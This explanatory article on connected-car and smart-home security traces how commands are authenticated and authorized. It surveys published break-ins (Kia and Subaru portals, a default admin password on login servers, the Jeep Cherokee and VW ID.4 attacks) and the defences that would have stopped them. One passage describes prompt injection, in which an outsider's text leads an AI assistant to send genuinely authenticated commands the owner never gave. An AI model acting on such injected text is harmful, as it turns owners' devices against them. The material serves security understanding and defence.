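# Security and reliability of connected household devices and vehicles, and whether one can report or disable another

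## How cars and household devices are connected

A connected device is a household appliance, robot, camera or vehicle that exchanges data or commands over a network. Examples include a robot vacuum that uploads a map of an apartment and a car that its owner can unlock from another city. Most of these devices depend on a back end, the maker's servers, to exchange data and commands with apps. Many also use AI. Cars use machine-learning software to recognize pedestrians and plan a path, and a growing number have an assistant that talks with the driver.

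A device that takes instructions from outside may take them from the wrong person. Because devices share servers, home networks and radio channels, one device may also provide a way to reach another. An owner, maker, authority or attacker might try to make a vehicle's AI report or disable another vehicle or device. Whether that works depends on how the connections work and who checks what along the way. The easiest way to see this is to follow a single command.

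### Unlocking a car from a phone

When an owner taps "unlock" in a car's phone app, the first check is on the person holding the phone. This check is called authentication, which means proving who or what is sending a message, much as a hotel guest proves their identity by showing a passport at the front desk. For Stellantis cars, Mopar's *Connected Services Remote Door Lock/Unlock FAQs* lists a username, a password and a PIN as requirements for activating remote services on a phone.

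The request then travels over the internet to the back end, which must check authorization, meaning whether an authenticated sender may do what it asks to this particular device. *Set up remote access*, the Android Open Source Project's guidance for carmakers that run Android in the dashboard, contains a hypothetical sample design for remote tasks such as overnight updates. In this design, a server stores a link between one user and one vehicle, which the owner creates by logging in from the car. During that login, the server must verify that the vehicle number in the request belongs to the vehicle sending it, or find other proof that the user currently owns the car. Without this step, a customer with a valid login could claim a stranger's car. The design does not specifically cover door locks, but a door command needs the same checks.

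Authorization flaws are common in practice. Wang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits*, collected 649 confirmed vulnerabilities, most of them from eight competitions in China. Teams attacked 48 cars from 19 manufacturers, then had to repeat each attack on a second car of the same model to which they had no legitimate access. Authorization flaws were the largest type, at 36.4 percent, and 37.8 percent of all the flaws lay in the back end. (Contest entries show where skilled people find flaws in about two weeks. Criminals may look elsewhere.)

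If both checks pass, the back end sends the command over the cellular network to the telematics unit, the car's built-in modem and computer, which keeps listening at low power while the car is parked. In the Android design, the unit checks that it is talking to the real server, and the server authenticates the unit and addresses only that car. The cellular link offers too little protection to replace these checks. *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (Bitsikas, Veara and Ranganathan, 2025) tested a Tesla Model 3 and a Cybertruck and found that a rogue base station could hijack the connection and that an outsider could inject text messages without the driver noticing. Neither attack comes close to opening a door, but they are a good reason to attach the proof of origin to the command itself.

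A digital signature lets the recipient of a message check who sent it and whether it has been altered. The sender computes a short code, the signature, from the message and a secret number called a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but cannot produce one. If even one character of the message is changed after signing, the verification fails.

Tesla requires signatures on commands from outside apps. According to Tesla's *Developer's Guide to Virtual Keys*, the app's developer keeps the private key, a trusted user adds the public key to the car, and the car verifies the signature before it carries out a command such as unlocking a door. Tesla's servers forward the command to the car only if the app also holds a valid access token from the user, according to Tesla's *vehicle command* documentation.

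Tesla claims that this arrangement prevents even its own servers from using these functions. If so, someone who broke into the servers could not open cars through them alone. But Tesla can remotely add keys to cars sold through its business program, and Model S and X cars from before 2021 do not support the protocol. The protection also depends on software in the car, which Tesla writes and updates.

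The command then has to get from the modem to the door. In many cars it passes through a gateway, a computer that controls which messages can move between parts of the vehicle's internal network. *Apples and Cars* (2022), a comparison of car and smartphone security, describes a layout in which the gateway divides the car's control computers into domains by function and filters the traffic between them. This is an example of isolation, which means separating devices or components so that control of one does not give access to another. *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), voluntary guidance from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, recommends gateways that pass only messages on an approved list. It also recommends separating the computers with wireless connections from those that control braking, steering and propulsion.

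The last stretch is the CAN bus, the shared wiring that the car's control computers use to exchange short messages. Every computer on the bus receives every message and acts on the ones that concern it. The original design has no way to verify which computer sent a message. *Evaluation of Attack Vectors and Risks in Automobiles and Road Infrastructure* (2020) treats this weakness as inherent to the architecture. The computer that runs the doors therefore unlocks them when it receives a well-formed unlock message, whoever sent it. A confirmation then returns to the phone. According to Mopar, the whole process can take three minutes or more.

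All the real checking therefore happens before a message reaches the CAN bus. An attacker who gets past the gateway, or finds a car with a weak one, faces few further checks. Motor1's *Can Someone Really Hack Your Car?* recounts how two researchers in 2015 went from a Jeep Cherokee's entertainment system to some of its driving functions.

### Turning off a heater through a home hub

A heater can work much like the car, with an app, a maker's server and a Wi-Fi connection. A home hub, a controller on the local network, can shorten the path that commands take. Under Matter, an open standard for home devices backed by Amazon, Apple, Google and Samsung, one hub can command products from many makers. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (Nino, Minning and Guan, 2026) explains how the hub gets permission to do so.

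When the owner installs the heater, the hub obtains a passcode from a label on it, usually as a QR code. The passcode shows that whoever is setting up the heater has it at hand. The hub then examines a certificate from the heater's maker that identifies the heater as a certified product. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority that both sides trust, that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder. A driver's license works similarly, since a police officer who has never met the driver can rely on the office that issued it. A certificate is easy to copy, so the hub also sends a challenge that the heater must sign with the matching private key. If the signature is valid, the hub issues a second certificate for use within this home's group of devices, which the standard calls a fabric.

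From then on, an "off" command has to pass two checks. First, the hub and heater authenticate each other with their fabric certificates and set up an encrypted connection, as Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter security model* explains. The heater then checks its access control list, which records who may do what to it. There are four levels of access: View allows reading, Operate allows commands, Manage allows changes to the configuration, and Administer allows everything, including changes to the list itself. Switching the heater off normally takes Operate. If the sender lacks the required level, the heater rejects the command. According to Matter SDK's *Access Control Guide*, this rule applies to every read, write and command.

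The heater is better protected than the car door in this respect, because the heater itself makes the final check. But the factory check applies only to the heater, which must show that it is a certified product. The hub does not have to, so any entity can act as a controller, as Nino and colleagues point out. The hub that installs a device also becomes its administrator. If an attacker takes over that hub, its certificate remains valid and the heater will switch off on command, because authentication identifies the hub but not who is operating it.

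A device in one fabric cannot control a device in another without explicit authorization. However, a single heater can belong to several fabrics at once, which lets a household use, for example, Apple's and Google's systems side by side. Each added fabric gives another administrator the power to turn the heater off.

### Where the AI sits

Both of these chains use ordinary software, such as passwords, signatures and access lists, rather than AI. Remote unlocking would work just as well in a car with no learned model. AI comes in at the ends of the chain, where it may issue a command or turn raw sensor data into information worth sending.

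Vehicle AI means the learned software in a vehicle. It includes the driving system, which Wang and colleagues divide into perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception labels what the sensors pick up, and prediction estimates where those objects will move. Planning chooses a path, and control turns it into steering and braking. Of the four, only planning and control issue commands, which go to their own vehicle.

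A car's conversational assistant usually runs on a different computer from the driving system. BMW Group's *Four Superbrains for the Neue Klasse* assigns infotainment, automated driving, driving dynamics, and basic functions such as vehicle access and climate control to four separate computers. DRIVEN Car Guide's *BMW unveils next-gen 'Superbrain' tech for Neue Klasse vehicles* places voice interaction and cloud-based AI in the infotainment computer, so in this design the assistant is separate from both automated driving and vehicle access. Data links still connect the computers, and what the assistant can do depends on which requests the others accept from it.

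Tesla's assistant Grok shows how quickly a maker can change what an assistant does in cars people already own. At its launch in July 2025, Grok issued no commands to the vehicle, InsideEVs reported. By February 2026, when it reached the UK and the rest of Europe, it offered navigation, according to The Independent's *Tesla rolls out Grok AI assistant to UK and Europe*. In July 2026 it may have gained the ability to adjust the climate and open the glovebox, according to *Tesla 2026.26 Summer Update* (2026) by BASENOR, an accessory seller that was relaying a social-media account. BASENOR's *Tesla Confirms Grok Will Take FSD Driving Commands Soon* (2026) expected Grok to accept spoken instructions for the driving system around September 2026.

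Household devices show a similar split. The models in a robot vacuum recognize furniture and cables, and its navigation software uses the result to steer the vacuum. A security camera's model classifies what is in view, such as a person, a parcel or a car, and the camera sends an alert. The camera doesn't command other devices by itself, but the owner can add a rule that makes a classification trigger a command, such as "if the camera detects a person, turn on the porch light". Of these systems, only the assistant in a smart speaker normally commands other devices. It turns speech into requests and passes them to a hub or a back end, which may have permission to control the lights, the heater and the front door.

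### Security and reliability

Security is the ability to resist an adversary, and reliability is the ability to keep working despite accidental faults. Drivers cannot easily tell which has failed. According to Motor1, faulty sensors, electrical problems and software bugs can cause symptoms similar to those of hacking. A car that stops responding is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

The two aims can also conflict. In the Android Open Source Project's design, a factory reset wipes an identifier in the car, but the servers receive no notice and keep the old one. The next remote task wakes the car, then fails because the identifiers don't match. If the car has just changed hands, this failure protects the buyer, since the previous owner can still wake the car but cannot make it carry out a task. If the owner reset their own car, the failure is a nuisance, since there is no attacker to stop.

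### What "report", "disable" and "be made to" mean

Reporting another device can mean sending data about it to a company or the police, as when a car uploads video in which a neighbor's license plate is legible. Such video may be useful to an investigator. Reporting can also mean making a formal accusation. Some vehicles exchange direct radio messages with each other and with roadside equipment, a technique known as V2X, and sign the messages with credentials from an authority. A vehicle can tell that authority that another vehicle is sending implausible data, and the accused vehicle may lose its credentials as a result.

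"Disable" covers a wider range of actions. Someone with the right permission can send a stop command, which the device accepts because it passes every check described above. An attacker can cause the device to fail. An authority can also withdraw a vehicle's credentials so that others ignore its messages. The vehicle then drives as before, and only its radio warnings lose their effect.

A device can be made to report or disable another in three ways. Its maker may build in a function that does this automatically. An authorized person, such as the owner, an employee of the maker or an official with legal powers, may use a function that exists for the purpose. Or an attacker may force the device to do it. A software fix can stop the attacker, but it doesn't prevent a maker or an authority from using a function as intended. Limits on that use have to come from law, contracts or a design that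 leaves the function out.

A car's ordinary software can upload a video or relay a command without AI, so attributing these actions to the car's AI would misidentify both the cause and the remedy.

### Four routes between two devices

One device can affect another through four main types of connection, and a single incident may use more than one.

- **A shared back end.** Two cars of the same make never need to exchange a message, because both take commands from the same servers. Whoever controls those servers, or finds a missing authorization check in them, may be able to command both. NHTSA advises that a credential taken from one vehicle should give no access to others.
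- **A shared local network.** A camera, a heater and a parked car may all use the home Wi-Fi. A compromised device there can send messages to its neighbors, and the outcome depends on whether each neighbor checks the sender, as a Matter heater does, or trusts anything on the network.
- **Direct radio.** V2X messages pass between vehicles with no server in between. They tell the receiving vehicle about position, speed or hazards, and its own software determines the response.
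- **An AI assistant with access to both.** An assistant that can read a message on one device and operate another joins the two even if they share no network. It may also take text, sound or images from an outsider as instructions, which is known as prompt injection. The assistant's own credentials are genuine, so the device at the far end may receive a properly authenticated and authorized command that its owner never gave.

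## How a flaw in the maker's servers exposes many devices at once

The maker's servers are the most direct way to get from one account or device to many others, because they are already authorised to send commands to all of them. An attacker who controls the servers does not have to break the security of any individual car.

Most of the break-ins that researchers have published since 2024 were simple. A website or server was missing a check, which let the researchers use functions the maker had built for its customers, dealers or staff. None of these attacks went through vehicle AI.

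### One token and thousands of vacuums

In February 2026, one valid login token gave access to about 6,700 to 7,000 DJI Romo robot vacuums in 24 countries. A login token is a string of characters that a server issues after a successful login, so that an app or device can identify itself in later requests without resending the password. The token was genuine, but the back end did not check whether its holder had any right to access the other vacuums, which is a failure of authorization rather than authentication.

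Many connected devices exchange messages with their maker through a message broker, a server that sorts messages into named channels. A device subscribes to a channel and receives whatever anyone publishes there. AWS's *Remote commands and geofences*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business for companies that run connected vehicles, describes a typical arrangement in which the back end publishes a command on a channel whose name contains the vehicle's identifier. The vehicle carries out the command and replies on a second channel, whose name also contains the identifier.

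The broker needs a rule that limits each device's token to that device's channels, because separate channels organize messages but don't restrict who can read them. Suppose a maker has 7,000 vacuums online and one token leaks. The rule limits the exposure to one vacuum. Without it, whoever holds the token can subscribe to every channel, which exposes all 7,000. If the token also allows publishing on the command channels, its holder can operate the vacuums too. Longer passwords and better encryption wouldn't reduce the number exposed, since neither limits what a stranger can do after logging in.

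The same omission occurs in back ends of other designs. Khakimov, a security tester at Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity, found it while examining his own motorcycle. *How I hacked 100,000+ motorcycles (including my own)…* calls the flaw an insecure direct object reference, which means that the server acts on any record specified in a request without checking that the record belongs to the person making it.

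In both cases, an ordinary credential was enough to reach strangers' devices. Of the published back-end cases, these two come about as close as any to one device being used against another.

### Portals for dealers and staff

Besides customers, dealers log in to a carmaker's back end to enroll new cars, and support staff log in to look up accounts. The websites they use therefore need access to other people's cars. Sam Curry, a security researcher who has examined many carmakers, found two of his most serious flaws in these websites.

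Curry's *Hacking Kia* describes the first, which he and four colleagues reported in June 2024. When someone buys a Kia, the dealer sends a link that connects the car to the buyer's account. The researchers tried to use the token in such a link to reach functions meant for dealers, and the server correctly refused. But the dealer website let anyone register, using the same kind of request as the customer website, and gave the new account a dealer's powers without checking that the person worked for a dealer.

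From there the researchers could look up an owner's name, phone number and email address, demote the owner to a secondary user and make themselves the primary one. They needed only a license plate number to start, because an outside service could convert it to the vehicle identification number. The process took about 30 seconds, gave the owner no notice, and worked even if the owner had no active subscription to Kia's connected service.

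An attacker could then generally do more with newer, better-equipped cars. The 2014 models on Curry's list exposed only their location. An attacker could also remotely unlock and start nearly all models from 2022 onwards, and some gave access to a camera. Many basic versions from the years in between exposed nothing.

The second flaw was at Subaru. In *Hacking Subaru*, Curry writes that he first tested the customer app in November 2024 and found its authorization sound. He and Shubham Shah, another security researcher, then looked for employee websites and found the administration portal for STARLINK, Subaru's connected service. Anyone with a valid employee email address could choose a new password for that employee's account, because the portal's password-reset function didn't require the usual one-time code or link that only the account holder receives. Another function on the same site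 revealed which addresses were valid.

The portal also asked for a second proof of identity after the password, but this request was only an overlay on the page in the browser. When the researchers removed the overlay, the portal worked normally, because the server never checked whether the second step had been completed. Visitors can change anything in a page running on their own computer, so a check that exists only in the browser doesn't stop an attacker.

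The portal could start, stop, lock, unlock and locate almost any connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. It also held a year of location history for each car, accurate to within five meters. Curry retrieved about 1,600 location points for his mother's 2023 Impreza. The car already sent its position to Subaru whenever the engine started, so an attacker could see where it had been by reading Subaru's records, without having to make the car report anything.

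To check that no other safeguard would stop them, the researchers asked a friend for permission to take over her car. They found it by its license plate, added themselves as an authorized user and unlocked it. She received no message about the new user or the unlocking.

Subaru repaired the flaw within a day, but Curry thinks such systems are hard to secure because employees need broad access to do their jobs. His example is an 18-year-old employee in Texas who can look up the billing details of a car owner in California without setting off any alarm. Fixing the password page stops this attack but does not limit what an employee, or anyone who steals an employee's login, can do.

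Eaton Zveare found a similar problem in February 2025, in a portal that more than a thousand US dealerships used. He presented it later that year at the security conference DEF CON 33 without naming the carmaker. Mexico Business News' *API Flaws in Automaker Portal Expose Data, Enable Car Control* explains that he created a "national admin" account by changing the code running in his own browser. This worked because the server again relied on a check that the visitor controlled.

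The new account let its user look up a car's owner by the car's identification number, or by a first and last name. The user could also pair any car with a new phone account and then unlock the doors with the phone. To pair a car, the user only had to declare that they were authorized to do so. According to OODA Loop's *Flaws in Major Automaker’s Dealership Systems Allowed Car Hacking, Personal Data Theft*, the flaw affected models made since 2012. Jalopnik's *White Hat Hacker Exploits Flaw To Unlock Cars And Data* adds that Zveare could track rental and courtesy cars in real time and cancel shipments of new cars to dealers.

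### Taking over the login server

In research they published on November 7, 2026, Shah and Curry went further and took over the servers that identify customers. Two car brands, which the researchers agreed not to name, ran their customer logins on the same identity software from ForgeRock, now part of Ping Identity.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* reports that an administration console on these servers still accepted the default username and password from the software's documentation. ForgeRock tells customers to remove or protect the console before putting the system into use. The brands had placed a web application firewall, which blocks suspicious requests, in front of the console, but the researchers got past it with a web address that resembled a request for an ordinary file.

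They then ran their own code on the identity servers, changed the email address and password of a test customer and logged in through the normal app. Cybernews' *Two carmakers breached with “admin” password* quotes them as saying that this gave them access to the car's location, door locks, and remote engine start and stop, as in the owner's app. They confirmed the results with the owner standing beside the car, because a server may accept a command that the car never carries out. They said they could have opened a session for any customer on the affected servers.

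An owner would have had little chance of noticing the password change. It did not log them out on their phone, so the app kept working, and the researchers could divert its notifications elsewhere.

This attack is almost the reverse of the DJI Romo case, in which the vacuum's back end identified each token's owner but didn't check what that person was allowed to do. The carmakers' back end may have matched every account to the right car, but an attacker who can reset any password can log in as the car's owner, and even a perfect authorization check will then approve the attacker's commands.

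In July 2026 Shah found another way into the Australian systems of one of these carmakers. iTnews' *Admin creds left in carmaker app opened doors to vehicles* reports that the maker had left administrator credentials in a file inside the Android app that customers downloaded. The credentials were meant for a test copy of the system but also worked on the live one. The researchers could use a license plate to find the customer, reset the password, skip the second login step and unlock the car.

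Shah told iTnews that the American systems had been "definitely a lot harder" to enter because their firewall was stronger. In Australia he also had help from an AI model. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* reports that the researchers had the model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, guess addresses on the server until it found an unprotected one that could overwrite passwords. A person could have found the same address by guessing, but the search would have been tedious.

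An attacker may also get in through another company. *Grand theft telematics* describes a 2025 audit of one carmaker by the security firm Kaspersky, which began with a flaw at a contractor. The contractor's system for tracking tasks and bugs held a file of hashed passwords for a telematics server. (A hash is a scrambled form of a password that a server can check a login attempt against but cannot easily unscramble.) Separately, a misconfigured firewall exposed some of the carmaker's internal servers. The testers logged in to one of them with a password they had already obtained and found a second contractor's credentials, which gave them full control of the telematics infrastructure.

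### Reach and repair

The flaws differed less in their reach than in how quickly the makers repaired them.

| Case | Found | Vehicles within reach | From report to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kia | June 2024 | Almost any suitably equipped Kia made after 2013 | About nine weeks |
| Subaru | November 2024 | Almost any connected Subaru in the US, Canada and Japan | About 16 hours |
| Dealer portal | February 2025 | Models made since 2012 | Before Zveare's public talk |
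| Two brands' login servers | Early 2026 | Cars linked to any customer account on the servers | About two hours |
| Australian systems | July 2026 | Cars of any customer with remote functions enabled | Within hours, according to iTnews |

Infosecurity Magazine describes the last two cases as involving two automakers, but iTnews, which interviewed Shah, describes one carmaker with two brands. Infosecurity Magazine also notes that Shah does not mention in his post whether the Australian flaws have been fixed.

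The two-hour repair was possible only because the flaw was on a server rather than in the cars. One change protected every car at once without a visit to a workshop, so centralization helped the defender as much as the attacker. Kia's nine-week delay is harder to excuse. Curry sent four reminders after his report before Kia replied in August that it had repaired the flaw and was testing the result.

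Kia concluded that nobody had used its flaw maliciously, Curry states the same about Subaru's, and the dealer portal's owner found no evidence of earlier misuse. These findings are only as reliable as the records behind them, and a command from a hijacked session can look much like one from the owner. For the 2026 flaws, Infosecurity Magazine notes that the researchers neither report any malicious use nor say whether they looked for it.

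Ransom gives criminals a motive to exploit such flaws. Upstream's *When Grey-Market Loopholes Leave Cars Open to Ransom* warns that weak account checks can leave drivers locked out of their cars, and that this could grow into ransom campaigns against whole fleets. Upstream sells security monitoring to carmakers, so its forecast of fleet-wide ransom deserves some caution.

The researchers unlocked, started and stopped only cars that they owned or had permission to use, and none of the accounts describes stopping a car that someone was driving. Earlier work by Curry and others on more than a dozen car companies came closest to disabling vehicles. Curry estimated that the flaws they found would have let attackers locate, unlock and start 15.5 million vehicles, or disable their starters. Companies also sell ordinary products that can deliberately disable a vehicle in this way, for example to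 lenders and fleet owners.

### What a count of flaws can miss

In a 2026 paper in the *Software Quality Journal*, researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology examined 413 automotive vulnerabilities from 2022 to 2024 and compared them with those of a decade earlier. Studies like this can show where people are finding flaws, but they are a poor guide to how many flaws exist or how much harm they could do.

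One reason is that many flaws never enter the usual public catalogue, which gives each flaw a CVE number so that makers and researchers know they are discussing the same one. The default password of 2026 has no such number. The Russian-language article *Хакеры получили доступ к аккаунтам владельцев двух автобрендов* (2026) explains that the fault lay in how the brands had set up their servers, not in ForgeRock's software. Khakimov got a number for the motorcycle flaw, but he writes that he struggled to get it. A search limited to CVE entries would therefore find the motorcycle flaw but miss the one that affected two car brands on two continents.

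In a count of disclosures, a flaw that opens one car from the next parking space counts the same as a flaw that opens every car a company has made in ten years. Curry's *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry* lists findings at one company after another, including full administrator access at Reviver, which makes digital license plates. That access covered all of Reviver's customer accounts and vehicles. Such a list could reasonably be counted as one disclosure or several dozen, and the choice changes the total.

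Finally, the number of published flaws depends on who tests which systems. A researcher can buy a car and take it apart, but probing a carmaker's servers without permission may be a crime, which probably keeps the number of published server flaws down. A rise over ten years could mean that back ends have become less secure, that there are more of them, or that more people have started testing them. The Chinese contests described earlier avoid some of this difficulty because their organizers invited the attacks. Back ends accounted for a large share of the flaws in that collection, which suggests that the cases above are not unusual.

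### Which defences would have worked

**Per-device authorization** was missing from the DJI Romo and motorcycle back ends, and would have limited each incident to a single device. It would also have helped with the dealer and staff portals if the makers had applied it to those users. A dealer needs access only to the cars on its own lot and, while the work lasts, those it is servicing. Under such a rule, a stranger who registered as a Kia dealer would not have had access to any cars. The drawback is that staff would have to show a reason, such as an open support request, before looking up a customer. The rule would not have helped against the login-server attack of 2026, in which the attacker used the owner's identity.

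The obvious remedy for that attack was to have **no default or embedded credentials**. Without the default password, the researchers would have needed another way into the console, and without the file in the Australian app, Shah would not have had the administrator login his attack relied on. Anyone who downloads an app can take it apart, so a credential inside it is public from the day of release. Makers can search their apps for credentials before each release and make sure that a login for a test system fails on the live one.

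Several governments have banned default passwords, but mostly in consumer products. In the United Kingdom, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its regulations have banned universal default passwords on consumer connected products since April 2024. Each product must come with its own password or let the user set one. California has had a comparable rule since 2020. These laws were passed in response to cameras and routers that shipped with the same password, which made them easy to take over for botnets, and they do not cover a password on a carmaker's login server.

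The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further for household devices. It requires products to have a secure configuration by default, and it treats the maker's remote data processing as part of the product if the product needs it to work. Its main duties apply from December 2027. The act would cover a vacuum's back end, but it excludes cars subject to the EU's vehicle type-approval rules, so it would not have applied to the login servers of 2026 either.

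Another defence is to require **confirmation at the vehicle** before the back end enrolls a new owner. The car could show a code on its screen for the new owner to enter in the app, similar to the Android design described earlier, in which the owner logs in from the car. This would have stopped the Kia takeover at its last step, because enrollment would have required some evidence instead of only a declaration in the dealer portal. At Subaru, it would have kept the researchers from adding themselves to their friend's car, but it would not have protected the location history, which was on the server, or stopped commands sent directly from the staff portal. It would not have helped in 2026 either, because the attacker took over an existing owner's account and enrolled nobody. Someone with brief access to the inside of a car, such as a valet or a former partner, could also still pass the check.

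An **alert to the existing owner** helps with that last problem. It is also cheap, so its absence at both Kia and Subaru is hard to defend. It can't prevent a 30-second takeover, but it can prompt the owner to call the maker before the attacker returns to the car, and it would expose a stalker who hoped to follow someone for months. The 2026 case shows that the alert must not go only through the app, because an attacker who controls the account can redirect it. A message to the old email address and a notice on the car's screen would be harder to suppress.

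These measures all concern access to individual cars. A **rate limit on fleet-wide commands** is meant to limit the damage if one of them fails. A dealer might enroll a few dozen cars in a day, so the back end could refuse the hundredth enrollment or hold it until a second person approves. Unlocking one car would be as easy as before, but an attacker who wanted to stop ten thousand would have to do it slowly, giving anyone monitoring the system a chance to notice. Upstream likewise recommends that makers monitor requests for abnormal patterns.

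The limit has to be enforced somewhere the attacker doesn't control. In the 2026 case, the researchers ran their own code on the login servers, and in Kaspersky's audit, the testers had full control of the telematics infrastructure. An intruder with that much access can switch off a limit enforced on the same machines. The remaining check would have to be in the car, as with Tesla's signed commands.

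## Breaking into a vehicle and reaching its controls

An attacker who takes over a carmaker's servers mostly gains the commands that owners and staff already have, such as unlocking a door or starting the engine. Owners' apps can't disable the brakes of a moving car, so an attacker who wanted to do that would normally have to break into the car itself. The attacker would first take control of a computer that communicates with the outside world through a radio, a port or an added accessory, and then use it to reach the computers that run the steering, brakes or engine.

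Many demonstrations break into a vehicle without reaching its controls. An attacker who controls the infotainment system, the computer behind the central screen, may be able to record a conversation or read the driver's messages. Whether the attacker can also stop the car depends on what separates that system from the brakes.

### The Jeep Cherokee in 2015

Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, two American security researchers, broke into a 2014 Jeep Cherokee and reached its controls, as they described in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015). They entered through the infotainment system, which had its own cellular connection on the Sprint network. A service on that system accepted commands without authentication, and Sprint's network let one customer's device contact another's, so the researchers didn't need to be near the car.

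Reaching the CAN bus took more work because the infotainment system's main processor, which Miller and Valasek now controlled, could not send CAN messages. A second, smaller chip could send them on both of the car's CAN buses, including the one that served the engine and brakes. The main processor could install new software on that chip, and the chip did not check whether the software came from the maker. They installed a modified version that sent messages of their choosing. The car's other computers acted on these messages because CAN messages included no proof of where they came from.

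In July 2015 they demonstrated the result with a WIRED reporter driving the Jeep on a highway near St. Louis. They changed the air conditioning and the radio, then interfered with the transmission so that the accelerator stopped working. Later, in a parking lot, they disabled the brakes at low speed. They could turn the steering wheel only in reverse, because the steering computer accepted such commands only when the parking assistant would normally send them. They got past that limit in 2016, but they used a laptop wired into the car.

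The work contributed to a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles, according to Motor1. Fiat Chrysler, which owned Jeep, sent owners a USB stick with new software, and Sprint blocked the traffic the attack needed. The block probably mattered more at first because it protected cars whose owners never plugged in the stick.

Carmakers also changed their designs. Starting with some 2018 models, Fiat Chrysler fitted a gateway that blocks diagnostic commands from unauthenticated tools. Since July 2024, all new cars sold in the European Union have had to meet UN Regulation No. 155, which requires carmakers to assess and manage the risk of attack over a vehicle's whole life. The regulation largely lets carmakers choose which barriers to use, so reaching the controls after a break-in can be much harder in one approved car than in another.

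### What contests measure

A skilled team can still break in. At Pwn2Own Automotive, an annual contest in Tokyo, teams win money for attacks that use zero-days, which are flaws the maker does not yet know about. The January 2026 contest paid $1,047,000 for 76 zero-days (Childs, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*, 2026). The previous year's contest paid $886,250 for 49, according to its organizer (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025*, 2025).

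The targets at Pwn2Own Automotive included car chargers, infotainment systems and automotive operating systems (Trend Micro, *Discovering critical vulnerabilities across connected vehicles, EV chargers, and automotive systems*). On the first day, teams broke into infotainment systems from Tesla, Sony and Alpine (Help Net Security, *Tesla, Sony, and Alpine systems compromised on day one of Pwn2Own Automotive*, 2026). One team ran out of time trying to break into a Kenwood unit (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*, 2026).

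The number of flaws rose by 55 percent in a year, but this is weak evidence that cars became easier to take over. Sony, Alpine and Kenwood sell screens that people install in cars they already own, and breaking into one on a test bench does not involve getting from the screen to a car's controls.

Prize money gives a rough idea of how much harder the second step is. The average payment per flaw in Tokyo in 2026 was just under $14,000. At the organizer's general contest in Vancouver in March 2024, the French security firm Synacktiv won $200,000 and a Model 3 for taking over a Tesla control computer with access to the CAN bus.

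### How far the Volkswagen ID.4 attack went

In November 2026, journalists from The Times watched researchers from the Hungarian company PCA Cyber Security take over the infotainment system of a Volkswagen ID.4 in Budapest. Infobae's *Investigadores espiaron conversaciones y siguieron por GPS a un Volkswagen ID.4* (2026) reports that they entered through Bluetooth, using four flaws that PCA had named PerfektBlue. The flaws were in BlueSDK, a Bluetooth program that the supplier OpenSynergy sells to several carmakers. heise online's *PerfektBlue* explains that the most serious flaw let an outsider run their own code because the program used an object in memory without checking that it still existed.

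Cybernews' *Experts hacked Volkswagen systems to turn up heat and secretly listen* reports that the administrator account on the hacked system had no password, so the researchers could easily extend their access. They then used two more flaws to get further into the car. Autotypos, a Greek car site, adds that they bypassed the protection that isolates the infotainment system from other parts of the vehicle.

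By the end they could track the car as it moved, read text messages and contacts from a connected phone, and record a conversation through the emergency-call microphone. They could also operate the heating, wipers and sunroof, play a spoken message and display a slide on the screen. Rinnovabili's *Attacco hacker Volkswagen* points out that they did not demonstrate control of the steering, brakes or accelerator.

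The attacker had to be within about five to ten meters of the car, according to WinFuture's *Sicherheitslücken im VW ID.4* (2026), and someone inside had to accept a Bluetooth pairing request. A better antenna can extend the range but doesn't remove the need for pairing. PCA warns that other products using the same software might be open to attack before any pairing, depending on how their makers set them up. An attacker could also get in through USB, but this requires physical access to the car, according to TecnoAndroid's *Volkswagen ID.4, falla Bluetooth apriva il microfono dell’auto*.

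Volkswagen replied that customers and vehicles had never been in danger, and that attackers cannot reach the steering, brakes or accelerator. The demonstration is consistent with this but does not prove it, since the researchers may have stopped before finding a route. Their control of the wipers is hard to reconcile with Volkswagen's earlier statement to heise online, in 2025, that an intruder could not interfere with functions beyond infotainment, such as steering, driver assistance, the engine and the brakes. heise online had already called that assessment questionable, because many known attacks on cars began in the infotainment system and continued over the CAN bus.

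The repair was slow, and accounts differ on the length of the delay. OpenSynergy's *PerfektBlue* (2025) states that the supplier learned of the flaws in May 2024 and sent corrections to its customers that September. PCA told Volkswagen on June 19, 2024 that the flaws affected the ID.4, and published its findings in July 2025. Volkswagen was still distributing the fix for its oldest affected software in November 2026, 29 months after PCA's warning. Cybernews puts the delay at 18 months. heise online's *VW-Autos ließen sich 16 Monate per Bluetooth belauschen und orten* (2026) gives 16 months, which matches the time since PCA published its findings. It also counts hundreds of thousands of affected cars.

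Volkswagen says newer software was quick to correct, but older versions required changes to an existing update schedule and a new round of validation. According to Clubic's *Écoute de l’habitacle et suivi GPS*, cars with version 3 get the fix over the internet, while those with version 4 have to be taken to a workshop. Volkswagen has not announced a recall.

PCA, then called PCAutomotive, had gone further with a 2020 Nissan Leaf in work it presented at the security conference Black Hat Asia in April 2025. AutoSpies' *Hackers Discover SEVERE Vulnerability With Nissan Leaf* reports that the researchers entered through Bluetooth, reached the car's internal network and then set up a cellular connection that let them send commands from anywhere, including to the steering.

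One flaw in that model's Bosch infotainment unit switched off the firewall during startup and turned on a remote-login service meant for developers. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32063* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue, gives it a medium severity score of 6.8 out of 10. Such scores rate each flaw separately, so a flaw that is one step towards reaching the steering can still receive only a medium score.

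### Accessories and wires that bypass the barriers

An attacker who breaks into an accessory doesn't need a separate way to reach the car's controls if an installer has already wired the accessory to them. The KARR Security System is a small device that dealers fit under the dashboard to track cars on the lot and protect them from theft. When a car sells, the dealer offers the buyer paid use of the device and a phone app that controls it over Bluetooth. If the buyer declines, the device stays in the car with its radio on.

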